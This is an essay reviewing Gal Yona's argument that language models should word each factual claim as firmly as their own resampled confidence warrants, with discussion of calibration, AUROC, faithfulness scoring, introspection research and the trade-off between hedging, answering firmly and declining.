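# Gal Yona's case that honest language models must put their uncertainty into words

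## Confidence, calibration and honesty in earlier work on language models

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text piece by piece, usually drawing each piece at random from candidates weighted by probability. The same question can therefore get different answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) give an example in which five draws on the question "Who was the third president of the United States?" produce James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington. None of these answers expresses any doubt, so someone who asks only once cannot tell whether the model would give the same name every time.

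Researchers call this repeated asking resampling, and they use it to estimate how sure a model is. One way is to take the share of responses that do not contradict a given answer. "Thomas Jefferson" gets two out of five, a confidence of 0.4, and "James Monroe" gets 0.2. This share is the model's intrinsic confidence, or how sure it is of an answer, whether or not the answer is right. A hedge such as "I think" or "probably" would let the user see some of this confidence.

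Gal Yona, a research scientist at Google Research in Tel Aviv, argues that a trustworthy assistant should word each claim exactly as firmly as its intrinsic confidence warrants. Yona wrote her doctorate at the Weizmann Institute of Science on fairness in machine learning. She has since made her case in the paper *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024, with Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva), a workshop talk in November 2025, and a position paper in 2026.

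The 2024 paper includes real examples of the firm tone. Asked who wrote the screenplay of *The Dress*, a model given a plain prompt answered without hedging that it was Harold Pinter. When the prompt invited hedges, the answer was "probably Alex van Warmerdam."

### Calibration and discrimination

Most earlier work judged a model's confidence by its calibration. A confidence score is calibrated when it matches accuracy over many answers, so that 70% of the answers given a confidence of 70% are right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and gives every answer a confidence of 60%. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, but they can't be used to identify the 40 wrong answers, because every answer has the same score.

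This model lacks discrimination, the ability of a score to separate right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Here every pair ties, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

Many papers also report the Brier score, which mixes the two properties. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a model that puts 50% on everything scores 0.25. Three invented models, each with 60 right answers out of 100, show how far the measures can come apart:

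| Confidence attached to the answers | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | AUROC | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% on all 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 30% on the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| 20% on the 60 right answers, 10% on the 40 wrong ones | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

The model in the bottom row is severely underconfident, but its scores perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, so reading 20% as 100% and 10% as 0% would fix it. Rescaling can't help the model in the top row, because its scores give no information about which answers are right.

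### Two experiments from 2022

Yona contrasts her proposal with two papers in particular. The first is *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022), in which Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, to write a confidence level under each of its answers, either as a number ("61%") or as a word ("Medium"). Earlier researchers had mostly inferred confidence from the probabilities that a model assigns to its own words. But the same claim can be phrased in many ways, so a model can be certain of a fact and still give each wording of it a low probability. Verbalized confidence, which the model states outright, avoids this problem.

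Lin and colleagues used 21 kinds of arithmetic task. They left GPT-3's answers as they were and trained only the confidence attached to them. The target was GPT-3's measured accuracy on each type of question, so if it got 19% of some type right, every question of that type was labelled 19%. They concede that an easy question can get a misleading label. For example, "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low one because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplications. I think the labels resemble the top row of the table within each type of question, since an easy sum and a hard one get the same number.

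Training used about 10,000 addition and subtraction examples, on which GPT-3's median accuracy was 21%. The first test used questions with several correct answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208", and median accuracy was 65%. Stated confidence had a Brier score of 22.0 (on a scale of 0 to 100, where lower is better), against 34.1 for a constant guess carried over from training and 37.4 for the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. On the second test, multiplication and division, stated confidence scored 15.5, no better than the constant guess at 15.3, while the word probabilities did best at 10.4. A further comparison in the same paper lists different scores for stated confidence, 29.0 on the first test and 12.7 on the second. With either set of scores, stated confidence did best on the first test and worse than the word probabilities on the second. On the second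 test, it tied with the constant guess in one set and modestly beat it in the other.

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic wrote the other paper. They studied models of up to 52 billion parameters, mostly before any training as chat assistants, and asked them for two probabilities.

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a given answer being correct. The model first produces an answer, then sees the question again with that answer and the options "True" and "False". The probability it gives to "True" is the score. The list of presidents comes from an improved version, in which the model sees five of its own sampled answers before judging one of them. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. But without worked examples in the prompt, the scores were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%.

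P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that a model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes an answer. Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers to each of a large set of trivia questions and trained an added output layer to predict the share that were right. This predictor separated new trivia questions the model could answer from those it could not with an AUROC of 0.864. On arithmetic, the trivia-trained predictor's AUROC was higher, at 0.928, but its Brier score, where lower is better, was a mediocre 0.194. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training cut the arithmetic Brier score to 0.042. On LAMBADA, a test of completing passages of text, the trivia-trained predictor gave low probabilities to nearly everything and had a Brier score of 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 50%.

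Some of the behaviour looks like self-knowledge. P(IK) for an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame rose from 18% to 78% once the prompt included an encyclopedia article with the answer. But a predictor could also do well by learning which questions are hard in general. To test this, the team compared two models trained on different text, using only questions that exactly one of them got right. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that it got right and 0.408 on those that the other did. The difference is real but small, which suggests that general difficulty accounts for much of the score.

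Both papers check confidence against the correct answer, whereas Yona checks the wording against the model's own confidence. Lin and colleagues have the model print its confidence on a separate line, and P(IK) is a number that a user would never see, so neither paper puts the doubt into the sentence that makes the claim. Kadavath and colleagues tried having the model state a percentage in words, but saw no major gains in early experiments and set the idea aside.

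### What later work found about stated confidence

Teaching a model to hedge proved harder than teaching it to state its confidence as a percentage on arithmetic problems. In *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), researchers trained GPT-3 to add an expression of doubt when the probability of its top answer fell below a threshold. The model was right 74% of the time when it hedged and 83% when it did not, a difference too small to help a reader much. Expressions of certainty did not track accuracy, which was 79% with or without them.

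Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human ratings looked badly calibrated, although adjusting all their probabilities in the same way largely fixed this on three tests. Yona and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Katherine Tian and others that, for such models, confidence stated in words outperforms confidence read from the model's word probabilities.

Good calibration has also turned out to be a poor guide to how useful a confidence measure is. A 2025 study by Tom Sheffer and others, whose abstract appears on Google Research's *Gal Yona* page, tested nine models on four datasets. Weighting a model's repeated answers by confidence before taking a vote cut the number of attempts needed by over 40% on average, but the best-calibrated way of measuring confidence was the least effective here. Picking the right answer from several attempts requires confidence scores that distinguish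 right from wrong answers to the same question, which calibration across many questions does not ensure.

Training can make models better at expressing confidence. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) reports significant gains on single-turn factual questions from a small number of labelled examples. Still, what a model says about its knowledge can be inconsistent with the answers it gives. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) shows a model that correctly names lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but claims ignorance when the same question begins with "Do you know the answer?" In another example, the model admits ignorance when asked a question directly, but invents a detailed answer when asked whether it knows. These two examples don't show how often this happens, but they raise doubts about any method that relies on simply asking a model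 what it knows.

### What counts as an honest model

These measurements rest on different ideas of what honesty requires. Lin and colleagues call a model honest if it can put everything it represents internally into natural language and does not misrepresent any internal state. They note that good calibration does not guarantee this, because a model might copy the confidence levels of a well-calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. Kadavath and colleagues use "honesty" more loosely, to cover truthfulness (by which they mean factual accuracy), calibration, self-knowledge, explainability and non-deceptiveness. Yona and colleagues use "truthfulness" to mean conveying one's inner states accurately, which is close to what Lin and colleagues call honesty.

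In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) take a third definition from the *Analects* of Confucius, by which an honest model answers when it knows the answer and says so when it does not. To train for this, they use accuracy to test what a model knows. In their basic method, they draw several answers to a question and count the question as known if the share of correct ones reaches a threshold. The model then learns to give a correct answer to known questions and a stock apology to all others. A question that it gets right four times in ten must therefore count as either known or unknown. One variant adds phrases such as "I'm about 90% confident", but only to answers to questions that have passed the threshold.

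Yang and colleagues separate honesty from calibration more sharply in their glossary than in their training method. The glossary defines honesty as agreement with what the model has learned. Calibration, as researchers usually measure it, is agreement with the facts, so a well-calibrated model "is not necessarily honest". In their example, a model is trained on text in which Abraham Lincoln was the first president. "Lincoln" is then its honest answer under the glossary's definition, but the training method judges what the model knows by accuracy, so it would treat the model as not knowing the answer and teach it to apologize. Yang and colleagues accept this as a practical compromise, provided that what a model has learned mostly agrees with the facts.

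The first version of OpenAI's public rules for its models included "Express uncertainty" among the defaults, as listed in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*. For the February 2025 version, thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists it as a "guideline", while "Do not lie" has the stronger "user" rank. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the context of a conversation can shift a guideline, but only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default such as truthfulness. A user's taste for crisp answers might therefore be enough to reduce the hedging. The 2026 document also says that calibrated expression of uncertainty may need its own training techniques, and acknowledges that OpenAI's production models do not yet fully follow the rules.

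Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) comes closer to Yona's position. It treats deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy or placate people as a breach of honesty, which rules out some hedging. Its "Calibrated" standard is that a model's uncertainty should rest on evidence and sound reasoning, and that the model "avoids conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". A model that is sure of a falsehood and states it firmly meets only the second of these requirements.

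## Why the wording should match the model's own confidence

Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two contradictory answers to a question. If it firmly states one and leaves out the other, it misleads the user about how settled the matter is, even when the stated answer is right. Yona and colleagues build their argument on cases like this. An honest speaker does not firmly state something they are unsure of. Researchers can measure a model's confidence in each claim it makes without knowing whether the claim is true. The model's wording can therefore match its confidence, and should do so if the model is to be honest.

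In her November workshop talk, *Beyond Factuality* (2025), Yona presents this as a change of rule, from "Don't say incorrect things" to "Don't say decisively things you are not sure about". Her example is a model that describes Mark Bils as a macroeconomist at the University of Rochester, born on March 22, 1958. When asked directly for his birth date, the model answers May 15, 1958, and then April 27, 1958. Following the old rule would require the correct date, while following the new one only requires the model to detect that its own answers disagree. It could then add "I think" and "but I'm not sure" to the date, or give only the year, which is the same every time.

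### How the measure works

Yona and colleagues split a response R to a question Q into separate claims and give each claim A two scores between 0 and 1. Intrinsic confidence comes from resampling, with k new answers (20 in their experiments):

conf(A) = 1 − (number of new answers that contradict A) / k

Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim, judging only from the response:

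dec(A) = Pr(A is true | R, Q)

A second language model stands in for the reader. In the examples in its instructions, a claim introduced by "I think" has a decisiveness of 0.8. If a response places an event in "either the first or second episode" of a series, each episode gets 0.5.

Faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between the two scores, over the n claims in the response:

faithfulness(R) = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |dec(A) − conf(A)|

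Suppose the model in the Bils example gives the same job in all 20 new answers but contradicts the birth date in 12 of them. Its confidence is then 1.0 for the job and 0.4 for the birth date. If it states both claims firmly, the gaps are 0 and 0.6, the average gap is 0.3, and the score is 0.7.

| Wording | Decisiveness of the job | Decisiveness of the date | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
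| Both claims firm | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Job firm, date hedged | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.975 |
| The same hedge on both | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.7 |

With these numbers, hedging every claim scores no better than hedging none. The calculation doesn't use Bils's real birthday. One weakness is that the score is an average, so a biography with the same firm birth date and nine other perfectly worded claims would still score 0.94.

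The measure counts contradictions rather than exact matches because models often give the same answer in more or less detail. Suppose a model answers "Where was Barack Obama born?" with "Hawaii" half the time and "Honolulu, Hawaii" the other half. An earlier method groups two answers together only if each implies the other. "Honolulu, Hawaii" implies "Hawaii" but not the reverse, so that method separates the two answers and rates the model as uncertain. Yona's measure gives both answers full confidence because neither contradicts the other.

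This leniency can overstate a model's confidence. "Honolulu, Hawaii" scores 1.0 although half the answers never mention the city. Under the judging model's instructions, refusals don't count as contradictions either. If a model named David Beckham ten times and declined to answer ten times, its confidence in Beckham would be scored as 1.0. This hardly matters for models that almost always answer, but it would hide the uncertainty of a model that often declines.

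The 2024 experiments cover only uncertainty that comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, such as not knowing when an airline first served a meal in flight. Ambiguous questions call for different wording. If a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, a model might begin its answer with "If you mean the global premiere date". Researchers usually call uncertainty from a lack of knowledge "epistemic" and uncertainty from ambiguity or chance "aleatoric". The 2024 paper swaps the two terms, which can confuse people who read it alongside other work.

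### Two objections to calibration

Yona and colleagues want a model's wording to match its own confidence. In an appendix, they explain why they don't ask for calibration, where confidence matches accuracy, though it seems a natural goal because users mostly want to know whether an answer is right. An ordinary classifier learns from the same kind of labels that researchers later use to check its confidence. A language model learns to predict text, but calibration tests whether its claims are true.

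If a model cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, calibration would force it to hedge them all equally, and users would soon learn to ignore the "probably" on every claim. This objection applies fully only to a model that completely lacks this ability. The trivia predictor that Kadavath and colleagues trained could distinguish right answers from wrong ones fairly well, so hedges based on it would carry some information. Yona and colleagues reply that models are worst at making this distinction in the cases where a hedge matters most.

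Their other objection is a thought experiment about a model that learned from conspiracy channels and is highly confident in some falsehood. To be calibrated, it might have to say "I think A, but I'm really not sure", which would misreport its own confidence. Calibration and sincerity conflict here, as they do in Yang and colleagues' Lincoln example. But that doesn't settle which should take priority, since someone who asks this model about a conspiracy theory would be better off with the insincere hedge.

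### Feasibility and "honest mistakes"

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that faithfulness is feasible in principle, whereas eliminating errors may not be. A model with finitely many parameters can't hold every fact about the world, but its confidence is computable from its own weights. This makes matching words to confidence a "fully observable, closed-loop problem". The model only has to detect a confidence of 0.6 and choose a hedge to suit, even if that figure is unrelated to whether the answer is true.

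An outsider can estimate the model's confidence by drawing 20 answers, but the model has to choose its words while writing just one. A system could be faithful by drawing the 20 answers itself and counting the contradictions before it replies, but this would take roughly 20 times the computation. Doing it with less computation requires a model that can estimate its own confidence as it writes.

Even a perfectly faithful model would sometimes be confident and wrong. Yona and colleagues call such an error an "honest mistake", which only more knowledge can fix, though elsewhere they still class it as a hallucination, albeit "a faithful one". They argue that the model's wording would remain useful because it would have a clear meaning. "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" would mean that it might well give a conflicting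 one. They compare this to a doctor, whom patients trust for separating diagnoses from hypotheses rather than for knowing everything.

### Do repeated answers reveal a belief?

Calling the wording honest assumes that the model has beliefs to report. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, consider it plausible but unproven that language models have degrees of belief. They also doubt that repeated answers reveal them, partly because the spread of answers depends on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities. If a model puts 60% on one of two single-word answers at the standard temperature of 1, it will give that answer about 69% of the time at 0.5 and 55% of the time at 2. Keeling and Street suggest that sampling at the temperature used in training, without excluding unlikely words, would remove the distortion.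 Even then, they say, nobody has explained why the spread should track belief.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested whether confidence measured from repeated answers behaves like a coherent set of beliefs. They compared two-step questions, such as where a film's director was born, with the second step alone, with the director's name supplied. Anyone who can answer the full question can answer the second step, so confidence should never be lower on the second step. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was lower 31% of the time. Rewording a question also shifted confidence by 0.163 on average. The team sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which may account for some of this. They point out that the model's beliefs might be incoherent, or its answers might not reflect its beliefs.

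There is also evidence that models hold information that never appears in their answers. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes questions that a model failed to answer correctly in 1,000 attempts, even though a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) ranked the right answer above every wrong one the model had given. If such a model gave the same wrong answer every time, Yona's measure would score it as fully confident.

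The best evidence that models have something like beliefs comes from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026). Smolin and Wilder gave models 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. They inferred a single degree of belief for each case from a model's responses to some of the prompts, then used it to predict the other responses. The predictions were good for highly capable models, with concordance scores of 0.8 to 0.95 (a generalized AUROC, so 0.5 is guessing). These results make it more reasonable to speak of a model's beliefs, but they don't show that repeated free answers measure those beliefs, because the prompts asked for probabilities, choices and bets.

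Yona can avoid much of this dispute because she defines "I am confident" only in terms of what the model would answer next time. Under this definition, a hedge is a forecast of the model's behaviour, and it can be accurate whether or not the model believes anything. I think this is the most defensible version of her proposal, but it weakens the appeal to honesty, since a correct forecast is not the same as a sincere report. Even this forecast may fail when the user rewords the question.

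Yona and colleagues also allow for other measures of confidence, including ones based on a model's internal representations. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, applied three measures to the same chains of reasoning. For QwQ-32B on a set of very hard exam questions, average confidence was 0.82 by a measure that draws on internal states, 0.61 by word probabilities and 0.70 by resampling. Differences in scaling may explain part of the gap, but the same hedge could still be faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another.

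### Does a sincere but misinformed model serve its user?

Confident errors are common enough to matter. In one comparison in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), when at least 80% of the samples agreed on an answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time for GPT-4.1. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that over 68% of one class of confident errors persisted across ten resamples. Among answers given a probability of at least 0.95 by the model, agreement between samples was barely better than chance at finding the errors, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B. The spread of probabilities in the model's final layer did better, at 0.686 and 0.732. So some errors that look like honest mistakes under resampling come with signs of uncertainty inside the model.

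Other models can also expose such errors. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) compared five models of similar size from different developers. Among the answers on which a model's own samples varied least, the other models disagreed significantly more with the wrong answers than with the right ones. A user would want to know about that disagreement, but mentioning it would lower the response's faithfulness score, because a reader would find the claim less likely and its decisiveness would drop below the model's own confidence.

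Yona and colleagues reply that expanding a model's knowledge and wording its doubts faithfully are complementary, and that developers should do both. That is a fair answer, but the comparison with a doctor assumes accuracy as well as sincerity. Patients rely on a firm diagnosis because firm diagnoses are usually right, and a sincere but incompetent doctor would also separate diagnoses from hypotheses. Yona and colleagues, too, assume well-calibrated confidence when they illustrate the benefit to users. Much of the practical value of faithful wording therefore depends on calibration, even if faithfulness itself may not require it.

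### Can a model sense its own doubt?

A model might learn to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, without access to its own confidence. If its answers also tend to vary on rare names, it would score well on faithfulness, but it would wrongly hedge about a rare name it knows well. Yona and colleagues raise this objection and call it a "fundamental scientific risk". They do not claim to have ruled it out, and they recommend tests that could distinguish real self-monitoring from imitation.

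Such tests have given mixed results so far. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour appeared to use information that its behaviour alone does not reveal. In another study, models' judgments about grammar matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

A more direct method is concept injection, in which researchers add a pattern representing a concept to a model's internal activity and ask whether the model notices anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to check that a self-report depends on the internal state, and not just on text the model has already written. Anthropic's Claude models detected some of the injections. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a control in which only the prompt pushed the model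 toward a concept and its internal activity was not tampered with. Four openly available models often reported tampering anyway, which suggests that they detect something unusual without identifying its source. The team could not run this control on the Claude model from the original experiment. In a different kind of test, they found that simple classifiers using only the input did as well as models supposedly reporting on their own states. The rare-name habit would also be a shortcut that relies on the input alone.

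The evidence is more encouraging for confidence. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how Google's Gemma 3 27B rates its own answers. They found a confidence signal that forms just after the answer, before the model processes any request for a rating. When they replaced the activity there with activity from a low-confidence answer, the rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The signal also explained 38% of the variation in ratings, compared with 10% for the probabilities of the answer's words. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether this counts as introspection in a stronger sense. A rating that depends on an internal signal may be enough for Yona's purposes. But the answers in this experiment contained no hedges, so it is unclear whether the same signal could control the wording of a claim.

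*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) gives a reason for caution. In models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Miao and Ungar found one internal direction that tracks how often the model answers correctly and another that tracks the confidence it states. The two directions were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). When Qwen2.5-7B had to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same response, a related comparison gave a similarity as low as −0.63. A faithful hedge has to appear in the same response as the answer, where this model's stated confidence conflicted most with its accuracy.

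## Why hedge instead of answering firmly or declining

A model that is unsure of an answer can state it firmly, hedge, or say "I don't know". In their 2026 position paper, Yona and colleagues argue that hedging is the best of the three. Firm answers include errors that users can't spot, and a model that declines often enough to avoid those errors also withholds many correct answers. The argument concerns short factual questions about obscure subjects that the model has to answer from memory, such as which US television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*.

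### More knowledge or better self-knowledge

A common measure of factuality is attempted accuracy, the share of right answers among the questions a model tries to answer. Yona's 2025 talk describes two ways to raise it. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Training on more facts might raise that to 80. Or the model could learn nothing new but decline 30 of the 40 questions it gets wrong, which would leave 60 right out of 70, or 86%. Yona drew the same distinction in June 2026, telling VentureBeat that there are "broadly two ways to improve LLM factuality", according to The Executive Brief's *Google paper tackles LLM hallucinations with "faithful uncertainty" to beat the utility*.

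Yona and colleagues hold that most gains so far have come from more knowledge. Their main evidence is SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall that Yona helped build. In a November 2025 talk, she said that leading models attempt nearly every question on it despite very high error rates. According to the position paper, the few models that declined more often made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers. No model came close to combining wide knowledge with few errors.

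Newer models have weakened this evidence. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a similar benchmark called AA-Omniscience, with questions on business, law, health, science and software. A model's net score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that frontier models scored slightly above 0. By late October 2026 the best score was 54, even though the company had just removed the questions that had become too easy.

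The published hallucination rate needs some care. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals. A rate of 11% for a model with 58% right answers therefore means that about 5% of all its responses were wrong. This table converts the published results for three models into outcomes per 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
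| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 76% |

Gemini 4 Carbon, then available only to selected users, had the highest net score when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it. It gave 10 fewer right answers per 100 than Claude Fable 5.1, but also 17 fewer wrong ones.

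Google seems to have got there partly by having Argon decline more often. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon got 50% right on the benchmark's previous version, five points less than Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Yet Artificial Analysis credits lower hallucination for part of Argon's improvement on its overall index. Declining more often is not always progress, though. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 63% right on the same version and had almost the same net score as Argon, 43 against 42. Per 100 questions, Argon gave about 11 fewer wrong answers than Astra but also 13 fewer right ones.

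### The utility tax

Yona and colleagues call the right answers that a model loses by declining the "utility tax". A model that could perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones would decline only the wrong ones and lose no right answers. The size of the tax therefore depends on discrimination, which is how well the model separates the two, and a well-calibrated model can still lose many right answers.

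To show this, they ran a simulation with 25,000 artificial answers, a quarter of them wrong. They drew confidence scores for the right answers from a distribution that leans high, Beta(1.8, 1.0), and scores for the wrong answers from one that leans low, Beta(1.0, 1.3). The two distributions overlap heavily, giving an AUROC of 0.71. They then rescaled the scores to make them almost perfectly calibrated. They had the simulated model decline every question with a score below a threshold, and raised the threshold until wrong answers fell from 25% of all questions to 5%. At that threshold, the model also withheld 52% of its right answers.

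Out of every 100 questions, this model initially answers 75 correctly and 25 incorrectly. It ends up answering 36 correctly and 5 incorrectly, and refuses the other 59. Because the 5% target is a share of all questions, about 12% of the answers it still gives are wrong. Under the same two distributions, getting errors down to 5% of the answers given would require the model to withhold about 97% of its right answers.

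Better discrimination lowers the tax. In a simulation, Yona and colleagues estimated it at about 28% for an AUROC of 0.85, and below 5% only for an AUROC of 0.95 or higher. In the studies they reviewed, most AUROC values for realistic factual questions were between 0.70 and 0.85. One method averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies, the task most like recalling obscure facts. However, both models are now old, and the simulation did not measure any real model's tax.

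Gemini 4 Carbon's results allow only a rough check, because its tax depends on how many questions it would get right if it had to answer all of them, which Artificial Analysis does not report. If it would get 68 out of 100, the same as Claude Fable 5.1's score, its 58 right answers would mean a tax of 15%. A 28% tax would mean it could get 81 right. Even if it could answer every question correctly, its tax would be only 42%, so the simulation's 52% can't describe Carbon on this benchmark. SimpleQA Verified has different questions, though, and might give a different result.

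Yona and colleagues also cite more direct evidence that models can't detect many of their own errors. In 2025, Adi Simhi and others documented factual errors that models make with high certainty, which a confidence threshold would let through. In another 2025 study, Manas Joglekar and others trained models to write a "confession" after an answer, reporting any instructions they had broken. The models learned to confess to intentional violations, but this did not carry over to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues conclude that a model can't be trained to report an error that it does not represent internally. The result fits that conclusion, but the failure to carry over may also reflect what the training rewarded.

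Longer reasoning does not reliably help either. Several studies in the paper found that models that reason at length hallucinate more and decline to answer less often. Yona and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards reaching an answer.

### What a hedge saves

Consider 100 answers that a model holds with 60% confidence, and assume that its confidence is calibrated, so that 60 are right. Nothing in the scores distinguishes the 60 from the 40, which leaves the model with one policy for the whole group:

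| Policy | Right answers the user receives | Wrong answers stated firmly | Wrong answers with a hedge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer firmly | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedge | 60 | 0 | 40 |

Hedging keeps the 60 right answers and warns the user about the 40 wrong ones. Yona and colleagues call this "reliable utility".

A hedge is useful because how sure a user needs to be before acting on an answer depends on how much harm a wrong one would do. Suppose that acting on a right answer is worth 1 to the user, acting on a wrong one is worth −c, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, acting on it is worth p − (1 − p)c on average, so the user should act when p is greater than c/(1 + c). For someone playing a film quiz, c might be 0.5, so any answer with more than a one-in-three chance of being right is worth using. For a patient checking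 the dose of a medicine, c might be 9, and the answer would need to be more than 90% certain. If the model conveys that it is about 60% sure, the quiz player can use the answer and the patient can ask a pharmacist. A refusal would help only the patient, and after a firm answer neither of them would know there was a risk to weigh.

All of this depends on calibration. If only 30 of the 100 answers were right, the hedge would be just as faithful, but the user would receive 70 wrong answers that sound probably right. Even the quiz player would lose by relying on the model's answers.

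Yona and colleagues also propose to count an error as a hallucination only if it is stated with unwarranted confidence. Under this definition, an error with a suitable hedge is "a hypothesis offered for consideration". In the example, hedging would cut the number of hallucinations from 40 to 0 while the number of wrong answers stayed at 40, so to that extent the definition renames the problem. A developer could also reach a rate of zero by making the model hedge every answer, so the new hallucination rate means little without a faithfulness score.

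Still, a user who heeds the hedge is less likely to be misled, whatever the errors are called. This benefit depends partly on the user, and it disappears if they ignore the hedge or copy a date into a spreadsheet without the "I think". Hedging also doesn't help with high-certainty errors, because a faithful model would state those firmly.

### Do users want hedges, and do they use them?

One objection is that people prefer decisive answers, so developers who train models on human ratings will get decisive models. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal doesn't cover creative work, where invention is welcome. They add that in long answers, a model can express doubt about a single date or line of code without getting in the user's way. This makes hedging less annoying, but it doesn't show that people would rate a hedged fact as highly as a firm one.

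There is better evidence that hedges change what people do. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and others, 404 participants answered medical questions, some of them with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but...", participants trusted it less and agreed with it less often, and their own answers became more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy improved because participants relied less on the engine's wrong answers, although some overreliance remained. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. How a model hedges may therefore matter as much as whether it hedges, and a decisiveness score from a judging model won't necessarily capture how people react to each phrase.

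A 2025 study by Mark Steyvers and others comes closer to testing Yona's proposal. Participants estimated the probability that a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were right. They overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its default explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, participants' confidence moved closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

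Both studies support hedging as a way to help people judge answers. But a company may still not welcome a change that makes people trust its product less, even if it helps them make better decisions.

### Could better probes make hedging unnecessary?

Some researchers think that models represent the truth internally and that current methods are too crude to extract it. If they are right, a better probe could raise the AUROC far enough to make the tax negligible. Yona and colleagues consider the search for such a probe worthwhile, but they doubt that a single internal signal for truth covers the whole range of obscure facts. Probes that work on one set of questions have often failed on others. They say that signals of confidence are already available, and that models that reason at length express their confidence better even though they hallucinate more.

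Discrimination can also improve without a better probe, as in Hamidieh and colleagues' method, which compares a model with others. Hamidieh told MIT News that the team tried many more complex approaches, but that using models from different companies worked best. A system built this way could decline or hedge on some answers that the original model would repeat with full confidence. Together with Gemini 4 Carbon's results, this makes the conjecture about limited discrimination look too pessimistic, at least for systems that can consult several models. The case for hedging would remain unless separation became nearly perfect, because the system would still have to choose among the same three policies for any answers it could not clearly sort as right or wrong.

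In their position paper, Yona and colleagues suggest a good way to settle such disputes. Developers often announce a lower error rate that they achieved just by making the model decline more often. Yona and colleagues want developers to publish the full curve of right answers against errors, and to show that a new method gives more right answers at the same error rate. They also recommend checking for side effects, since training a model to decline obscure questions can make it evasive about well-known facts or less useful for coding.

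Another worry is that work on hedging will draw effort away from making models more knowledgeable. Yona and colleagues answer that developers already have strong commercial reasons to add knowledge. They also accept that in newer areas, such as questions about images, models can still become much more accurate before their ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones becomes the main limit.

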